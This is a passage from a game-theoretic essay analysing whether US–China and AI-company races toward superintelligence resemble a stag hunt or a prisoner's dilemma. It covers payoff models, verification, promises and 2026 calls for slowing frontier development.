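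The stag hunt payoffs depend largely on the assumption about survival. A state that only wants to be safe gains little from dominating a rival that is already holding back, so W is close to 0 and even a small chance of disaster makes R greater than T. A merely "non-negligible" risk could therefore be enough. If a state wants supremacy, or thinks it can never be safe while its rival has nuclear weapons, W is larger, and it takes a larger risk to make R greater than T.

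Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of a state that would race. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those two outcomes equally bad, so it races and accepts the 10 percent risk.

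This example is still a stag hunt. If the bad outcomes are worth −1 and everything else is worth 0, and the United States would come first if it built, then R = 0, T = −0.1, P = −0.1 and S = −1. The trust threshold is therefore 90 percent. The United States is 80 percent confident that China will hold back, which is below the threshold. Verification would have to be very good, though not perfect, to close that gap.

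Their payoff table for a trust dilemma suggests a much lower threshold, but it seems to contain a mistake. Players get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector gets 0. With these numbers, a player should cooperate even against a defector, so this is a harmony game, but the text says that each should defect if the other does. Swapping the 2 and the 0 produces the game described in the text, with a threshold of 1/9.

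### A stag hunt from shared gains

Shared gains, as well as danger, can create a stag hunt. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, an essay for Fortune, Babic and Wong (2026) start from what the United States and China could gain together. They associate races with goods that only one side can enjoy and that neither can keep from the other. They see AI models as different. OpenAI can shut out Chinese users, but one person's use of a model doesn't prevent another's, and anyone can run the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases openly. Their "stag" is partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as escalation caused by one side overestimating the other's threat, and partly the benefit of commercial development.

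Babic and Wong's argument mainly raises R, whereas the arguments from danger lower T. In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, raising R to 6 produces a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 1/2. But this works only if the gains depend on cooperation. If a country could race and still trade and use its rival's open models, T would rise along with R. The fact that many people can use a model at once doesn't settle whether the gains depend on cooperation, and two rivals can't both have military advantage.

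In RAND's model, shared benefits matter in another way. If AGI spreads quickly, the country that comes second does almost as well as the first, so B is close to A. With A = 10, x = 0.25 and c = 1, raising B from 2 to 8 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2. The winner's advantage is small here, whereas in *The Manhattan Trap* it is overwhelming. The two arguments for a stag hunt therefore rest on nearly opposite assumptions about the technology, and evidence for one tends to weaken the other.

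### What brings the prisoner's dilemma back

Countries act on the danger they perceive, so a low estimate of the risk is enough to bring back the prisoner's dilemma, even if the estimate is wrong. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same danger. If one country instead puts c at 1 and the other at 3, with A, B and x as in the table above, the less worried country will accelerate whatever its rival does. The more worried country will then accelerate too, if it knows its rival's estimate.

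A bigger prize has the same effect. With c = 3, raising A from 10 to 15 makes the RAND game a prisoner's dilemma again. So does lowering x from 0.25 to 0.05, which makes victory depend more on speed. One reader of Papenhausen's post argued that for someone who cares about what humanity might do with the resources of the universe, winning could be as good as catastrophe would be bad. Those payoffs move the crossover back to Ash's 50 percent. The reader also noted that individual leaders might hope superintelligence would save them from aging and death. Papenhausen doubted that government officials were considering this, but thought the heads of AI companies might be.

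The prisoner's dilemma can also return when both sides consider AI very dangerous, if each trusts its own project. Whether to race against a restrained rival depends only on the risk from one's own AI. In Papenhausen's model with D = 9W, suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent if it wins and 50 percent if its rival does. Racing alone is worth 0.5W, more than the 0 from mutual restraint. Racing together is worth −2.25W, and holding back alone is worth −5W. The company is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it thinks a race between the two has a 27.5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If both projects were equally risky, the game would become a stag hunt at 10 percent.

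## Why rivals may still race when both prefer restraint

Two rivals who both prefer restraint can still end up racing, because mutual racing is an equilibrium of a stag hunt too. Most of the models described so far also treat the rivals as equals, but real rivals differ in strength and hide much of their progress, and there are often more than two of them.

### When one rival is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. They assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, based on surveys of experts, and no chance if a pausing state wins. "Pause" here is closer to careful development than to a ban, because one of the two states still wins when both pause.

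A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs each state C. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, and the more capable state is likelier to win. How much likelier depends on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. Let s be the safety level of a racing state (0.85), b = (1 − s) / σ, and v the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state then does better to pause

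- against a pausing rival if C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] (1 − e^−b) v − 1
- against a racing rival if C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] (e^b − 1) v − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these formulas give the four outcomes that Roussel and colleagues call preemption, trust, subversion and safe harmony:

| Capability gap | Preemption (both race) | Trust (stag hunt) | Subversion (only the laggard races) | Safe harmony (both pause) |
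| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.3 | Never | Never | C below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

Equal rivals are therefore in a stag hunt if a catastrophe would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Within that range, the trust threshold falls from 79 percent at C = 2 to 20 percent at C = 5.

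Inequality shrinks the range, and the game stops being a stag hunt once the gap passes about 0.13. At a gap of 0.3, the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning if both pause and an 82 percent chance if only the laggard races. Racing to regain those 13 points isn't worth a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard can raise its own chance from 5 to 18 percent by racing, so it races unless C is above 3.9. Assurance doesn't help, because the laggard already knows that the leader will pause. Still, the chance of catastrophe is only about 3 percent, because the reckless side usually loses.

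Uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier. If σ is 0.2, a state that races alone against an equal rival raises its chance of winning to 68 percent instead of 82, and the stag hunt range becomes 0.8 to 2.2. Above that range, both states pause.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This is evidence that people are worried, but it doesn't show how governments weigh the danger against the prize. And if C rose from 1 to 3, two equal states would only move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which they might keep racing.

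### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants online and had each play a company developing a technology; 340 people completed the experiment. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points (worth £2), or each player got 50 if they tied.

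A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who lost the race ran no risk of a setback. The risk therefore fell only on a winner who had played Unsafe, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the side that held back.

In any single round, Unsafe pays more whatever the other player does. Over the whole race, the risk changes the game. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the expected totals are:

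| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Trust threshold | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

The last column gives the average from the second round on. The trust threshold falls from 68 percent in the second row to 3 percent in the third, yet people chose Unsafe just as often. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that these two groups would differ, but found no difference. Participants' taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe play either.

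One reason may be that the participants weren't restricted to two strategies. When players can vary their choices, a single Unsafe choice against someone who always plays Safe is enough to win the whole prize at little risk, so always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this result barely reached statistical significance and lost it when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being further behind was associated with slightly lower estimated odds of choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and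 Han also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

### Hidden progress

Participants in the experiment saw every move their opponent had made. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when rivals can't see each other's moves. In their model, two AI companies choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a rate g, which is slower than a company's full speed. There is no danger until either company's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Cooperating means "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety knowledge, and defecting means going at full speed.

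A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β. Suppose first that each company sees the other's progress immediately. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the result depends on whether the effective hazard, a measure of the risk of disaster per unit of time when both race, is above or below two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Racing together makes profits grow faster than pacing together by 0.5, and the risk is too small to cancel this.
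- From 0.5 to (1 − g)α = 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company that is slightly ahead and slows down alone gives up growth of 1, but the risk it avoids is greater.

In the middle range, both companies prefer pacing, so the game works like a stag hunt. In the low range, they are better off if both race than if both pace, which makes the game a deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The public might disagree, but the companies in this model care about a disaster only because it would reduce their profits.

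AI companies have internal models that outsiders don't know about. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when the company deploys it, which is also when it starts to affect profits and risk. A company can therefore break an agreement and race unseen for the length of the lag. Its rival then races too, but never catches up.

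Suppose the risk is a constant 0.75 whenever capability is ahead of safety, and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3. Pacing is then an equilibrium only if the lag is shorter than about 0.27 units of time. In that time, a racing company could raise its profits by about 70 percent if its rival stood still. With a longer lag, each company would break the agreement even though both prefer keeping it, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If the risk is 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.61. At a risk of 1 or more, pacing can be an equilibrium with any lag, but with hidden progress, joint racing is still an equilibrium too.

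### Breakout and verification

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner objected that breaking out of an agreement on superintelligence would be too easy. He compared two kinds of nuclear agreement. Limits could be stable when both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, because secretly building more would not have overturned the balance. An agreement to have none would be unstable, because even a few hidden weapons would be decisive. He thought AI was like the second case if a lead of a few months was enough to dominate everyone else.

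Imperfect verification can meet this objection. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma has R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and d is the chance that inspectors catch a breakout early enough for the other side to race too. A side that breaks out then expects a payoff of 5 − 4d instead of 5, and its victim expects d instead of 0. If d is above 1/2, the game is a stag hunt. If d is 3/4, the trust threshold is only 1/5.

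But the required chance of detection, d, grows with the prize, T. If T is 50, d has to exceed 96 percent. Inspectors also have to catch the breakout in time, which is harder if progress is very fast. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strong if winning is worth vastly more than restraint and takes only months. It is weaker if building superintelligence alone is dangerous to the builder, as *The Manhattan Trap* maintains, because T is then lower.

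Better inspection can also endanger the state being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it creates this danger. If no level of transparency meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though an agreement would save them money. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

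AI seems likely to have the same problem. An inspector who can check what a data center is training might also learn how to copy the model or where to strike the building. Inspection would then lower S by making a state that holds back more vulnerable. Outside evaluators who report only whether a developer is complying could reduce this risk, though two companies could probably agree on a trusted evaluator more easily than two hostile states could.

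### What a promise is worth

If inspection is too revealing, the rivals could instead promise each other to hold back. Robert Aumann's *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) explains why this may not help. In its example, R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0, which is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 7/8. Suppose A promises to cooperate. A wants B to cooperate even if A secretly plans to defect, because B's cooperation then raises A's payoff from 7 to 8. A would make the promise whether or not it was sincere, so B learns nothing from it.

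A promise of restraint is uninformative whenever T, the payoff from racing alone, is greater than P, the payoff when both sides race, because a side planning to race would make the same promise to lull its rival. T is greater than P in RAND's model and in Papenhausen's, but not for Skyrms's hunters, who get the same value from a hare whatever the others do. A hunter who plans to chase hares has no reason to lie, so a promise can be informative. The same could hold for superintelligence if a state that races alone is much more likely to be attacked than one whose rival is also racing. T could then be less than P, and a state planning to race would not want its rival to hold back.

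A promise is better evidence that a company will hold back if making it would hurt a company that planned to cheat. For example, a company that lets inspectors in can expect them to expose it if it races, so a company that plans to race has a reason to refuse inspections.

### More than two developers

Suppose five developers could all benefit from restraint, but only if all five join. If one developer is 90 percent confident that each of the other four will hold back, and their decisions are independent, its confidence that all four will do so is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. This is enough if the trust threshold is 50 percent, but not if it is 80 percent. To reach 80 percent, it would need about 95 percent confidence in each.

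The odds are much better if restraint is still worthwhile with one defector, because the chance that at least three of the other four hold back is 95 percent. Decisions may also be linked, for instance if every developer is waiting for the same verification system or law. In that case, confidence or doubt about one developer extends to the rest.

There is little direct evidence on how the number of competitors affects racing. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game from the falling-behind experiment with up to five players. The effect of adding competitors differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but couldn't keep track of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

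### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter may have made it more believable that people at several companies want restraint. It gave the companies no way to check on one another, but the tools the employees asked for would let them do so.

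In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and speed, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Fudenberg and Koh note that such evaluators could shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn of a company's internal progress. The commitment gave rivals real assurance about Anthropic, but evaluators there can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing.

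Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. By Aumann's argument, their support was weak evidence of what they would do, because a company that meant to keep racing would also want its rivals to slow down. Anthropic had earlier said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to an article in Lawfare. A player in a stag hunt has the same preference, but Anthropic's statement was no more binding than the others' expressions of support.

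Later in September, six AI companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Audits could supply some assurance, but the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

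The antitrust suit is the clearest example of a change in payoffs that made cooperation less attractive. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, September, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Even if the suit fails, the legal risk lowers the payoff from mutual restraint (R) and so raises the trust threshold.

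In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. If Congress passed and enforced such a law, it would lower T for every American developer, and they would need to trust one another less. The law is still a proposal, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

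David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December). His criticism offers another explanation for Amodei's position, though it changed no payoffs directly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader can favor a pause simply because it expects to win anyway, while a laggard still wants to race. Amodei had already answered this kind of charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies (Fortune, 2026).

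An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments explain an accident, but it wouldn't show either of them what the other is training.
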